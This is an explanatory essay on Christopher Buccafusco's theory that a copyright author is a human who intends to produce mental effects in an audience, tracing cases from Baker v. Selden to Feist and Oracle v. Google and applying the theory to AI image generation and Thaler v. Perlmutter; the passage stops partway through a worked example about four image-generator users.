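# Christopher Buccafusco's "A Theory of Copyright Authorship" and AI-Generated Works

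## What US copyright law left unsaid about authors

Christopher Buccafusco's *A Theory of Copyright Authorship* (2016) is a *Virginia Law Review* article about who counts as an author in American copyright law. Copyright is the exclusive right to copy a work for a limited time, and in the United States it first belongs to the work's author. Buccafusco argues that judges and scholars never worked out what makes a person an author, and proposes that an author is a human being who intends to affect the minds of an audience. He was then teaching at Cardozo Law School in New York. According to his Duke Law profile, he joined the faculty in 2022 and works on copyright, patents, industrial design and artificial intelligence.

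The article predates the spread of programs that generate text or images on request. Buccafusco names artificial intelligence as one of the developments that will make questions of authorship more frequent, and the article's abstract presents his theory as a new approach to them, but he does not analyse any work made with AI. Courts and the US Copyright Office have since had to rule on such works, so the gap he found in the law now matters in practice.

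### Two words in the Constitution

Article I of the Constitution covers copyright and patents in a single sentence. It lets Congress promote "the Progress of Science", which in the eighteenth century meant knowledge broadly, by giving "Authors" exclusive rights in their "Writings" for "limited Times". It also lets Congress reward inventors for their discoveries in the "useful Arts". The framers did not define any of these words.

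The words limit Congress as well as empower it. Congress relied on this clause to pass a trademark law in 1876, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in the *Trade-Mark Cases* of 1879. Justice Miller reasoned that writings are "the fruits of intellectual labor", while a trademark requires "no fancy or imagination, no genius, no laborious thought". Congress therefore cannot make someone an author just by declaring them one.

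Congress can, however, protect less than the clause allows, and it always has. Buccafusco draws a large circle for what Congress may protect, which is every writing of every author, and a small circle inside it for the kinds of work Congress has chosen to protect so far. The first Copyright Act, of 1790, covered maps, charts and books. Congress added prints in 1802, music in 1831, photographs in 1865, and paintings and statues in 1870. It added sound recordings only in 1971, although judges had already accepted that they were writings in the constitutional sense, and it added architecture in 1990. The Copyright Act of 1976, still in force, protects "original works of authorship", a phrase the House committee chose so that the Act would not use all of Congress's constitutional power. In its report, part of which appears in Open Casebook's *Week 1*, the committee described the history of copyright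 as one of "gradual expansion" and treated electronic music, filmstrips and computer programs as new forms that had needed no new statute.

Buccafusco's theory is mainly about what Congress has the power to protect. When he writes that a gardener or a chef can be an author, he means that Congress could protect gardens and dishes, though he thinks it should do so only if their creators need the incentive. For works that Congress already protects, the theory can also be used to determine which parts the copyright covers.

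The committee deliberately left "original works of authorship" undefined, and the Supreme Court had offered it little guidance. In a 1954 case about a lamp whose base was a statuette of a Balinese dancer, Justice Douglas asked whether a sculptor is an "author" in the constitutional sense. "We have never decided the question," he wrote, and the Court did not decide it then because neither party had raised it.

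### Original, creative and fixed

The Court has said more about what a work must be like. The leading case is *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist, which published regional telephone directories, took listings without permission from Rural, a small Kansas telephone company. Of the 46,878 white-pages listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, and four of those were fictitious entries Rural had planted to catch copyists. Rural still lost, because names and numbers are facts, which it had not created, and putting them in alphabetical order took no creativity.

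The Court held that a work is original only if its author made it independently, without copying, and it shows "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The Court set a very low bar for creativity. It also explained that a work can be original without being novel. If two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, both poems are original. The Constitution requires both independent creation and creativity, so Congress cannot waive either.

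Buccafusco uses "originality" only for whether someone copied a work, which is a yes-or-no matter. He keeps it separate from creativity, in the sense of novelty or cleverness, because creativity comes in degrees. Copyright also requires fixation, which means that someone must record the work in a form stable enough for others to perceive or reproduce it. A person who whistles a new tune on the way to work has no copyright in it because they haven't recorded it.

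Suppose an engineer uses some cleverness to design a new brake pad for a car, copies nobody, and makes the pad in solid material. The brake pad is original, creative and fixed, yet few people would call it an author's writing. It would get no copyright anyway, because Congress separately limits protection for useful objects. But those limits are Congress's own choice and belong to the small circle, so they do not explain why a brake pad falls outside the large one. Buccafusco concludes that the list lacks a fourth requirement, authorship. He faults the Court in *Feist* for asking whether Rural's arrangement was creative but never whether making it was the kind of thing that authors do.

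### Authors as people who express ideas

The usual judicial view of what authors do is that they express ideas, and that copyright covers the expression and leaves the idea free for everyone. The distinction goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, from the Supreme Court's 1879 term. Charles Selden had published books explaining a bookkeeping system that showed the accounts of a day, a week or a month on one page or two facing pages. The books included blank forms with ruled lines and headings. Baker sold account books on a similar plan, with different columns and headings. The owner of Selden's copyrights argued that nobody could use the system without substantially copying the forms, and that the copyright therefore covered the system too.

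Justice Bradley, whose opinion WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) reproduces in full, distinguished Selden's book from the accounting method it taught. He wrote that "the object of the one is explanation; the object of the other is use." Anyone could use Selden's method, but nobody could reprint his explanation of it. A contrary ruling would have given Selden a monopoly on the method without the novelty examination that patent applicants must undergo. Bradley treated ornamental designs and pictures differently, writing that "their form is their essence" and that their purpose is the pleasure of looking at them.

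Bradley never used the word "expression", but later judges built the idea/expression distinction on his opinion. According to the commentary in Primary Sources on Copyright, a historical archive, the case was decided when copyright was growing from a right against reprinting into something much broader, and judges were looking for ways to contain it. Congress wrote the distinction into section 102(b) of the 1976 Act, which denies copyright to any idea, system, process or method of operation. CALI's *Chapter 2*, part of an online casebook, notes that the Supreme Court has several times called this exclusion a constitutional requirement.

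The Court considered what makes someone an author in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). A lithographic company had put on sale 85,000 copies of Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. It argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs, because a camera merely transfers to paper whatever stands in front of it. The justices disagreed. They defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and writings as all the forms that give "visible expression" to the ideas in an author's mind. Sarony had begun with a mental conception of the picture and had realised it by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and drawing out the look he wanted. The Court wrote that "we decide nothing" about ordinary photographs, whose chief merit is accuracy. Buccafusco takes this as a sign that photographers had to meet some further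 requirement, and complains that the Court never explained what it was, but the quoted words only leave the question open.

His main objection to this line of thought is that judges cannot tell ideas from expression. Joseph Heller could not own war satire by writing *Catch-22*, but his rights must cover more than his exact words, or a plagiarist could escape by changing a few of them. The plot and characters lie somewhere in between. Judge Learned Hand, who faced the same problem with plays in 1930, imagined a series of increasingly general summaries of a play. He thought protection ended at some point in the series, but wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

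It is hard even to name the idea in a photograph. In one New York case, a photographer took a picture of a businessman's shoes and lower legs from the top of a building, with the street far below. He sued over a similar picture and lost because the court held that the two had only ideas in common. Another judge later asked whether the idea was a businessman contemplating suicide, the same scene from his own viewpoint, or just the desperation of urban professional life. The more specific the idea, the more of the picture anyone may copy, and the distinction between idea and expression gives a judge no way to choose how specific to be. The idea is even harder to name in music. Buccafusco doubts that anyone can say what a composition by Arnold Schoenberg is about, and if no one can, there is no idea to separate from the expression.

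Buccafusco also thinks the formula misdescribes many authors. A composer, or an abstract painter like Jackson Pollock, may have no message and want only to stir feelings or thoughts. This is the weaker of his two complaints, and he partly concedes it in a footnote, where he allows that the logical problem goes away if "idea" covers feelings, emotions and other mental states, as the philosopher Darren Hudson Hick proposes. He also grants that the distinction works tolerably well for plays. In *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, the idea is star-crossed lovers, and the expression is Shakespeare's words, plot and characters.

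### Authors as people who choose

For codes, lists and instructions, judges have tended to stop looking for an idea and ask whether the maker could have done things differently. The clearest example is *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental Plans Association*, in which Easterbrook (1997) wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. Since 1969, the association had published a code that sorts dental procedures into groups and gives each procedure a five-digit number. Delta also published the code, and the association sued.

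The trial judge ruled for Delta. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the judge reasoned that the code was comprehensive and so left no room for creative selection. The judge considered its arrangement creative, but also systematic and useful, so it fell under section 102(b). The judge added that the code did not express an author's judgement because a committee had produced it.

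Easterbrook reversed the ruling. He called the code a taxonomy rather than a system and pointed to the choices in it. The numbers could have had four digits or six, and a procedure called guided tissue regeneration could have gone into the 2500 series instead of the 4200 series. Since others could have classified the procedures in "any of a dozen different ways", he found the classification creative and upheld the copyright. The copyright scholar William Patry (2005) objected to the label "taxonomy". He argued that the code "described nothing" and merely listed existing procedures, and that talk of taxonomies distracted from the real question of whether someone who copied numbers out of a protectable book had infringed.

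Buccafusco objects to the reasoning about choice. He sees the dental ruling as following from *Burrow-Giles*, where Sarony's choices also decided the case. It is easy to guess that Sarony made his choices to get a graceful picture, but Easterbrook never asked why the association had made its choices. Without an answer, the test protects too much. The engineer with the brake pad also chose among many possible shapes. Rural could have listed its subscribers by first name, by telephone number or at random, yet it had no copyright in the arrangement it chose. A year before the dental case, a different panel of the same appeals court refused copyright in a set of yogurt recipes, calling them procedures. The cook had picked the ingredients for a curried turkey and peanut salad about as freely as the dentists had picked their groupings, but the panel did not consider those choices.

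In 2014 another federal appeals court relied on choice in Oracle's suit against Google over packages of Java software. Buccafusco reduces its reasoning to a syllogism. Programs are expressive if they are creative, and creative if the programmers chose without constraint; Oracle's programmers had so chosen; therefore the programs were expressive. The judges did not ask why the programmers had included what they did. (The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021 on other grounds and left open whether the code was copyrightable.)

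The choice test has more merit than this suggests, because it answers a real worry about monopoly. If there were only one workable way to number dental procedures, a copyright in the numbers would give its owner control over classifying the procedures, much as Selden's side had wanted control over a way of keeping accounts. If there are a dozen ways, rivals can make their own numbers. Buccafusco suspects that economic reasoning of this kind lay behind Easterbrook's opinion, but objects that Easterbrook never checked whether the other ways were as good or as efficient. Judges can check, though, and in a 1998 case against West Publishing, the federal appeals court in New York considered the number of options, outside factors that made some of them unworkable, and earlier uses that had made some selections routine. An alphabetical telephone book rightly fails that version of the test.

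Counting the alternatives open to a maker also spares judges from investigating the maker's motives, and Buccafusco still accepts the count as evidence of them. A compact disc has to fit the player, so its designers probably did not choose its diameter for the impression it would make, whereas a painter has almost unlimited options. Buccafusco even allows that Easterbrook may have reached the right result. But people constantly select and arrange things for all sorts of reasons, mostly without being authors, so a theory of authorship has to identify which reasons count. Buccafusco therefore asks what relation must hold between a person and a thing for that person to be its author.

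## Intention, mental effects and form: how the theory works

Buccafusco defines an author as a human being who intends to produce one or more mental effects in an audience through some outward behaviour. A writing is any medium meant to convey those effects. Copyright covers the author's manner of producing the effects, if it is original, minimally creative and fixed, but never the effects themselves.

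Buccafusco borrows from philosophers of art to answer a legal question. He interprets the constitutional words using their history and copyright's purpose, which he takes to be getting the best supply of creative work at an acceptable burden to the public. Where the sources of interpretation conflict, he prefers the reading that serves this purpose.

### What an author has to intend

People intend several things at once when they make something, and Buccafusco sorts these intentions using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Jerrold Levinson. A semantic intention is about what a work should mean, for example that listeners hear a song as a parody. A categorial intention is about what kind of thing the work is. Someone who writes a string of words may intend it as a poem, a grocery list or a law review article. Semantic intentions often fail, as when listeners miss the parody. Levinson thinks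 categorial intentions "virtually cannot fail", as long as people can take the text in the intended way.

Levinson was writing about interpretation and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, holds that a work means whatever a suitably informed audience would most reasonably suppose the artist intended, even if the artist had something else in mind. Categorial intentions matter to him because they guide that audience. Readers who think a text is a grocery list look only for groceries in it, but they look for more if they think it is an experimental story. Buccafusco needs only one very broad category, things meant to affect minds. It includes poems, law review articles and grocery lists, since the writer of a grocery list wants to remind a shopper to buy milk.

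The specific effect the maker wanted is a semantic matter and has no bearing on authorship. A sculptor who tries to make a lion but produces something like a house cat is still the author of the sculpture. The artist Richard Prince, who reworked another artist's photographs, testified that he did not "really have a message", but the lack of a message would not count against his authorship either.

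Buccafusco imagines three people who make similar objects. Alice wants people to have certain thoughts, feelings and sensations when they look at hers and touch it. Bill makes his as a part for a house, where nobody will see it after installation. Cass makes his to hold flowers, but he also wants people to feel something when they see it. Alice and Cass are authors, and Cass's practical purpose does not disqualify him. Bill is not an author, even if a construction worker finds his object beautiful and takes it home as a centrepiece. Because the objects are so similar, nobody could tell from the objects alone which makers were authors.

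A diarist may not want anyone to read her diary. Before the 1976 Act, unpublished works fell outside the federal copyright system, and only state law could protect them. Federal protection now begins as soon as someone fixes a work in tangible form. Buccafusco assumes that Congress had the power to make this change, so he has to count diarists as authors. He does so by making the required intention conditional. The diarist must intend her words to affect a reader's mind if anyone reads them. This fits the law, but the requirement is weak, because she can meet it without planning to reach an audience, as long as she means to write the kind of thing that people read.

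### Why intention should count

The law could instead treat anyone whose work affects people as an author, whether or not they intended the effect. Buccafusco rejects this for two reasons, one of which is that it conflicts with how people ordinarily use the word "author". Hardly anyone would call a monkey an author because it happened to photograph itself with a phone, or a toaster an author because it burned the Virgin Mary's face into a slice of bread.

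These examples prove less than they seem to. The monkey and the toaster are not human, so the definition excludes them regardless of intention. Bill is a better test, but usage does not help much there, because most people would not call Alice an author either, but a sculptor. Usage also counts against some of Buccafusco's conclusions, since few people call chefs or perfumers authors.

A real monkey photograph raises a different difficulty. As Balganesh recounts in *Causing Copyright* (2017), the photographer David Slater wanted close pictures of a group of monkeys. He set up his camera, expecting the monkeys to approach, and one of them pressed the buttons and photographed itself. While Slater was considering a lawsuit against a website that had posted the picture, the US Copyright Office clarified that only a work created by a human being can qualify. Slater presumably wanted pictures that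 would affect viewers, so he had the right categorial intention, but it is doubtful whether this picture came about through his behaviour. The definition requires that link but includes no test for it, and Buccafusco says he does not grapple with the large philosophical literature on how intentions, actions and results are connected.

Buccafusco's other, stronger reason is economic. Copyright raises prices and restricts later creators. The usual justification is that the prospect of exclusive rights encourages people to make new works, and that prospect can only influence people before they create. Someone who does not mean to make a work of authorship is not responding to that incentive, so giving them a copyright would burden the public and bring it nothing in return. Buccafusco therefore wants courts to look at what the maker intended at the time of creation.

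This argument works well against accidents, but it does not explain why the engineer with the brake pad is not an author. If copyright covered brake pads, engineers would know in advance that they had one more reason to design them. To exclude them, Buccafusco has to rely on the Constitution's separation of authors from inventors. An intention to affect minds also does not show that copyright made any difference. People who keep diaries or photograph birthday parties rarely think about copyright, yet the theory counts them as authors.

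The argument also assumes that copyright exists to get works made, but it may encourage people to publish them too. Suppose a security camera records something extraordinary. Its owner might pay to distribute the film only if they had exclusive rights in it. Buccafusco mentions incentives for distribution only in a one-sentence footnote. If they count, there is an economic case for protecting some unintended works, and the only obstacle is the word "Authors".

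### Effects in the mind and effects elsewhere

Mental effects include thoughts, feelings, emotions and other states of mind, and the maker must intend the work to produce them directly. A faster processor may make its owner happy, but its direct effect is on the speed of the computer. A light bulb, a new plastic and a more economical engine also have their direct effects outside the mind, and they belong to patent law. Judges usually separate copyright from patent law by asking whether something is expressive or functional, but Buccafusco would have them ask where it produces its effect.

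A single object can have both functional features and features intended to produce mental effects. A motorcycle's gas tank has to be hollow and hold enough fuel without adding too much weight or drag. Features chosen for these reasons might qualify for a patent. The designer may also have wanted the shape to seem sexy, the colour to look aggressive and the curves to feel arousing to the touch. Features chosen to produce such effects are potentially copyrightable.

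The theory does not limit authorship to works that people see or hear. Buccafusco thinks that a perfume or a dish can produce joy, lust or a sense of danger as richly as a concerto can, and he points to tactile art made for both blind and sighted people. Judges have been less receptive. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the feel of the Koosh Ball, a soft toy made of rubber strands, because the feel was functional. In a patent case, Judge Richard Posner readily accepted that a sex aid was useful. Buccafusco complains that nobody explained why pleasure through touch is useful when pleasure through the eyes or ears is not.

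Fixation is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because a recipe can fix a dish and a written plan of the order and timing can fix a fireworks display. An author can own only the combination of ingredients, so everyone remains free to use the ingredients. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused copyright in a public flower garden, reasoning that gardens are "planted and cultivated, not authored". Buccafusco replies that the law would treat a photographer of the garden as an author, although the gardener also selected and arranged things to create an experience.

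Buccafusco thinks chefs do not currently need copyright, because home cooks find elite dishes very hard to copy and professional norms discourage chefs from copying each other. Cheap food printers could change that, and Congress would then have the power to respond.

Mind-altering drugs are a difficult case for the theory. Buccafusco accepts in a footnote that a drug made to produce a particular set of mental effects contains potentially copyrightable authorship, which would seem to include an antidepressant. But a rival could match the drug's effects exactly only by copying the molecule, so copyright in the molecule would amount to control over the effects. That control would last much longer than a patent and require no examination for novelty. It would be close to the monopoly over a bookkeeping system that the Supreme Court refused to grant in Baker v. Selden. The theory could avoid this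 problem by requiring that the effect come from perceiving the work, which would exclude pills but still cover perfumes. Buccafusco does refer at one point to an audience that perceives the work, but he doesn't use the phrase to exclude drugs.

### The manner of producing an effect

If authors owned the effects they produced, the first composer to make listeners melancholy could stop everyone else from doing so. Buccafusco considers this harm too obvious to need much argument. Mental effects therefore remain free for anyone to use, as do basic materials such as single words, notes and colours. An author can own only a way of selecting and arranging materials to produce an effect. Buccafusco calls this distinction the effect/manner dichotomy and proposes that it replace the idea/expression distinction. On this view, every work resembles a compilation, because its author has combined elements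 that nobody owns.

Buccafusco applies his theory to a photograph of the basketball player Kevin Garnett. The photographer had told Garnett what to wear and how to stand, and to look "chilled out", and later sued the brewer Coors over a similar picture. Judge Kaplan reasoned in 2005 that a photograph can be original in how it depicts its subject, in its timing, or in the subject itself if the photographer created the scene. Buccafusco recognises only the first of these. In his view, copyright protects the angle, the light and the relationships the photographer set up between things in the world, such as Garnett, his clothes and the sky, but never those things themselves.

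Buccafusco says that his distinction is substantially easier to apply than the old one, but it leaves much of the old difficulty in place. If the photographer of the businessman's shoes high above the street wanted viewers to feel dizzy, anyone else would be free to produce the same dizziness. The manner of producing it could be described broadly, as any view straight down past a pair of shoes to a street, or narrowly, as only these shoes at this angle in this light. The second photographer copied the manner on the broad description but not on the narrow one. To judge what is original in a photograph, Buccafusco relies on the "total concept and feel" test, which courts already use. He acknowledges that critics have attacked the test but thinks some overall judgement is inevitable. Judges following him would have a clearer idea of what to look for, but they would still have to decide how specifically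 to describe the manner.

### Four requirements and a telephone directory

Under the theory, authorship is a fourth requirement alongside originality, creativity and fixation. A whistled tune has an author but is not a writing until someone fixes it. Because the monkey's photograph can affect people who see it, it is a writing in Buccafusco's sense, though it has no author. A judge would apply all four requirements to each aspect of a work separately, starting with authorship. On this reading, section 102(b) adds no separate rule when it denies copyright to systems and processes, because they already lack protection to the extent that nobody designed them to affect minds.

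Rural's telephone directory shows how the test works. Rural printed names and numbers to inform readers, and informing someone is a mental effect, so the listings meet the authorship requirement. They fail on originality because Rural did not create the facts. The alphabetical order fails the authorship requirement itself, so a judge would not need to ask whether it was creative. Rural chose that order to make numbers easy to look up, not to tell readers how the subscribers were related or to make them feel anything.

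The Supreme Court reached the same result in *Feist* for a different reason. It wrote that compilers typically arrange data so that readers can use them effectively, and accepted such choices as original if the compiler makes them independently and with a little creativity. Rural lost because alphabetical order was "practically inevitable". The difference would matter for a directory with an ingenious new order that made searching faster. The compiler could have a copyright in that order under the Court's reasoning, but not under Buccafusco's if convenience was the only reason for it.

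The theory depends heavily on the distinction between helping readers and informing them. A screw manufacturer's part numbers encoded facts such as a length of one-eighth of an inch, and a federal appeals court called the numbers purely functional. Buccafusco thinks this was a mistake because conveying the length is a mental effect, although the numbers might still lack originality or creativity. By the same reasoning, the dental association's grouping of two procedures in its code is authorship if it was meant to show that they are related, but not if it was meant to help dentists who often look them up together, even though the two pages could look identical. An arrangement that makes information easier to find also works through the reader's mind, and Buccafusco never fully explains why that effect should not count.

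### Recipes and computer code

Suppose a programmer writes code that displays a video game character. The character is a picture meant to affect players, so copyright can protect it if it meets the other requirements. The code is one way of fixing the picture, as a drawing on paper would be. Whether the programmer also has a copyright in the code as a text is a separate question.

Buccafusco answers this by comparing code to a recipe. A pasta dish is an arrangement of starches, fats and proteins, and the recipe records it. Food lovers will recognise pasta in instructions to heap up a cup of flour, make a well in the middle and add nine egg yolks, but that does not make the recipe a separate work. If the writer chose the words because they were the easiest to follow, the words only record the dish. A brisket recipe full of Texan idioms is different because the idioms affect readers in a way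 that the brisket does not.

Code could have such idioms. A programmer might want readers of the code to feel sad, or might lay out the lines to look like one of Guillaume Apollinaire's picture-poems. Most working code presumably has no such aim, so under this theory it would have no copyright as a text, even if the images or sounds it produces were protected. A program that only adds numbers would have no protected output either.

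The rule about easy wording is too strict. The author of a good physics textbook also picks the words that are easiest to understand, and textbooks clearly have authors. Buccafusco could reply that a textbook is meant to produce understanding, while a recipe is meant to help someone make dinner. But a recipe can only do that if the cook understands it, so Buccafusco would need to say more about when understanding counts as the intended effect.

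The same problem arises in Oracle's case against Google, which concerned lines of Java code that identify ready-made tasks and show where each belongs in Java's hierarchy. JD Supra, a legal publisher, gives the example of Java.lang.Math.max, which identifies the task of finding the larger of two numbers. Google copied roughly 11,500 lines so that programmers who knew Java could work on its Android platform, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021).

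Buccafusco would have required Oracle to point to elements that the programmers had chosen in order to produce thoughts or feelings in human readers, beyond recognizing what the code does. The court would then have checked each element for originality and creativity, ignoring choices made for efficiency or to let Java work with other programs. Oracle had never had to identify such elements, so he thought the case should go back to the trial court for more evidence. Even with that evidence, a name like "max" would be hard to classify. A programmer can learn from it what the task does, as buyers could learn about screws from the part numbers, but it is also just a convenient label.

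When the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021, Justice Breyer assumed "purely for argument's sake" that the code was copyrightable, as quoted on the Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*. He then held that Google's copying was fair use, which the law permits even for protected works.

### Finding out why someone made a choice

Judges applying the theory would need ways to discover a maker's reasons. Buccafusco expects most cases to be easy, because composers, poets and photographers generally want to affect people, while designers of internal machine parts generally do not. A company that has advertised a product's efficiency will find it hard to deny later that efficiency was the aim. The number of options the maker had is also evidence. He does not think this inquiry would be unusually difficult, since courts already investigate states of mind when they decide whether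 someone infringed a copyright wilfully.

The theory is harder to apply when a choice has mixed motives. A curve on a gas tank may both reduce drag and look fast, and a judge cannot divide it between the two purposes. The example of Cass shows that a practical purpose does not rule out authorship, but Buccafusco does not say how much the wish to affect minds must have influenced a particular choice. For useful objects, he leaves the problem to existing law, which sometimes denies protection entirely. One appeals court refused copyright in a bicycle rack that had begun as a sculpture, because practical considerations had shaped the final design too much. Congress has generally not set a similar threshold for software, so judges would have to assess code feature by feature.

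Makers may also claim intentions that they never had. Buccafusco lets them adopt a happy accident while they are still making the work, but not afterwards. If a friend tells the designer of a bicycle rack six months after it is finished that it is beautiful, the designer cannot then claim to have intended its beauty. The rule is clear enough, but Oracle's programmers would have had to explain decisions made many years earlier, with a great deal of money at stake. Buccafusco concedes that some people will tailor their stories to win. Bill could claim at trial that he had always cared how his object looked, and because it looks much like Alice's, a judge could not learn much from examining it about whether he was telling the truth.

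## What the theory implies for works made with AI

The makers in Buccafusco's examples mostly shape things themselves. Someone who uses an image generator describes a picture in a prompt, and a program produces it. Buccafusco wrote almost nothing about that process. He mentions artificial intelligence once in his introduction, with a footnote listing articles by others, including one by Annemarie Bridy on the "artificially intelligent author". Some twenty pages later, he adds that AI "is challenging traditional notions of authorship", then turns to big data.

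A footnote about the monkey and the toaster refers readers to four later footnotes on "human vs. nonhuman authors", but those are mainly about audiences. In one, Buccafusco quotes the law professor Lloyd Weinreb, who dismissed talk of expression to a machine as a metaphor that nobody has reason to use. The other three are part of the discussion of the motorcycle's gas tank. The only other wording on the question is "human being" in his definition of an author, which he never defends separately. The rest is inference from what he wrote about gardeners, engravers and programmers, and he might not accept all of it.

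### The machine

Buccafusco's requirement that an author be a "human being" excludes an image generator no matter what it can do, but his reasons for requiring intention might not exclude one. He appeals to ordinary usage, but the monkey and the toaster did not mean to make a picture for anyone. If a system did mean to, people might or might not call it an author, since they already say that a chatbot wrote something.

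Buccafusco's argument from incentives is harder to satisfy. It would exclude a system that intended to move its readers but was indifferent to royalties. But if a system had that intention and also produced more or better work when it expected exclusive rights, it would satisfy both of his arguments, and only the two words in the definition would exclude it.

American judges have given similar reasons. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Millett pointed out that the Copyright Act assumes authors have lifespans, heirs, nationalities and signatures. It also defines a joint work by what its authors intend, and machines,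 she wrote, "lack minds and do not intend anything". She did not make any one of these attributes a condition of authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, were authors even though they could not own their copyrights. But she concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. Her point about intention supports Buccafusco's theory less than it appears to, because the provision she cited covers only joint works.

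Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage creative work. Judge Millett replied that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI still have every incentive they had before. She accepted that future machines might be different, gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, and left the matter to Congress and the Copyright Office.

On Buccafusco's theory, Congress could not use its copyright power to give Data a copyright, because a statute cannot widen the meaning of "Authors" in the Constitution. Congress would have to rely on another power, and he notes that a court upheld a law against bootleg recordings under the commerce power. The D.C. Circuit interpreted only the statute and expressly declined to decide what the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026,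 *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), so the constitutional question remains open.

### The developer

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the judges to consider it. They did write that the author of a work made with AI could be "the person who created, operated, or used" the system, so a developer might qualify as the author.

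A developer of a general image generator surely wants its pictures to affect people, which is all the intention the theory requires. But the developer has not decided the manner in which any particular picture will do so, such as how a fox will sit or what colour the sky behind it will be. The programmer of a video game character, by contrast, writes code that makes a computer display one particular face. The image generator's developer chooses how the system turns descriptions into pictures, which is a method, and the theory leaves methods to patent law. A developer who drew a character and wrote a program to show it in random poses would be the author of the character, but not necessarily of each pose.

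Thaler told the lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) that he had neither prompted his system nor edited the picture. Under the theory, his claim would therefore have to rest on having built the system or accepted its output.

### What the user chooses

Most people who ask for a picture want somebody to look at it and feel or think something, so users usually have the intention the theory requires. It is harder to decide whether they chose how to produce that effect or only the effect. A federal commission reported in 1978 that a computer does only what people direct it to do "in the way it is directed to perform", a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted with approval. That description fits an image generator badly, because its user often doesn't specify how to produce the effect.

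Words can determine the manner, though. Buccafusco adds that the creator of the video game character in his example would have the same copyright after writing "detailed textual instructions" for drawing it. The instructions would be a copy of the character, just as the code is. A long prompt could be a copy too. But a copy in the legal sense must allow people to perceive or reproduce the work, and the same prompt can produce different pictures. A prompt therefore fixes only the features it determines. If a prompt reliably produces a small fox in the lower left corner under a green sky, but the texture of the fur varies, it fixes the arrangement and not the texture.

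A user who chooses a prompt's words because the generator responds well to them is writing for a machine, so the prompt itself is no more a work of authorship than a plainly worded recipe.

For the features that a prompt leaves open, a user might appeal to adoption, which means accepting as one's own something one did not plan. Buccafusco takes the idea from *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings called mezzotints that reproduced old paintings. Judge Frank upheld the copyrights because the mezzotints differed from the paintings in more than trivial ways. He added that the differences would count even if bad eyesight or a clap of thunder had caused them by accident. An author who hits upon such a variation "may adopt it as his". Buccafusco stresses the act of adopting, though one could also read the case as making intention irrelevant. He builds on it in his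 rule that a designer may adopt a bicycle rack's accidental beauty, but only while making the rack. He thinks that too much of the creative process is unconscious for the law to demand a plan for every feature.

An image generator's output contains many features that its user did not plan. If approving a picture is enough to adopt it, anyone who keeps an output is the author of everything in it. A person who asked only for sadness would own the particular way the program conveyed it, and the rule that effects are free would restrict very little. The engraver and the designer were already making the object themselves when the accident happened, so adoption filled gaps in their own work. Buccafusco does not suggest that the construction worker becomes the author of Bill's house part by taking it home because he finds it beautiful. A user who only approves an output is closer to the construction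 worker than to the engraver.

The timing of the user's approval is also awkward, because by statute a work is created when it is first fixed, and a generator usually saves a picture before its user has seen it. The bicycle rack also exists before its designer can admire it, so Buccafusco presumably allows a little time. Approving a picture as soon as it appears might be early enough, but approving it after finding it in an old folder six months later would not be.

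Buccafusco's response to *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, the case about the flower garden, gives some further support to users' claims to authorship, because it implies that unpredictable results do not disqualify them. The judges objected that natural forces, not the gardener's intellect, determined how the plants would grow and look. Buccafusco answered that a gardener need not anticipate every form the garden may take, any more than the painter of an outdoor mural must. He also observed that the law would treat someone who set up a device to record the garden's sounds as an author, even though that person controls none of the sounds, but the recording might fail copyright's other tests.

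But the gardener selected and arranged the plants, and the recordist at least decides where to put the microphone and when to switch it on. Buccafusco also considered the judges' worry that a garden changes too much to count as fixed. He asked whether other gardeners who saw the plans or photographs would understand how the garden would look through the year. If we ask the same question about a prompt, other users could predict the features it specifies but little else.

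Buccafusco also accepts randomness when an author uses it deliberately, for example to communicate something about randomness. An artist who exhibited a hundred answers to one prompt to show how much they vary could claim authorship on this basis. Most users only tolerate the randomness and don't use it to make a point.

### Four people and a fox

Suppose four people use the same image generator. Dana types "a sad fox" and keeps the picture it produces. Emil writes a one-page prompt specifying where the fox sits, how small it looks against the snow, which colours to use and how much of the frame to leave empty. Farah uses Dana's prompt to generate forty pictures and picks the one she finds most moving. Goran generates pictures of varying brightness to test a camera sensor and does not expect anybody to look at them.

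Goran is not an author, even if his prompt is as long as Emil's. If one of his pictures happened to be lovely, it would be what Buccafusco calls a writing without an author, like the monkey's photograph.

Dana has the right intention, but she has contributed only a subject (a fox) and an effect (sadness), and nobody can own either. Whether the fox actually looks sad doesn't matter. She has nothing to claim unless her approval of the picture counts as adoption.

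Emil has a good claim to the arrangement he described, as far as it appears in the picture, but he would have to show that he chose it for its effect on viewers. Leaving half the frame empty only to make the picture fit a web page would not count. Since the theory assesses each aspect of a work separately, other people could copy the fox's face and the trees, which the program supplied, but not Emil's composition. A judge would still have to decide how specific a description must be to settle a manner. "A fox alone in the snow" probably isn't specific enough, and a page of instructions might be, but Buccafusco gives no way to find the boundary. Emil's claim could also fail if the composition was copied or too ordinary.

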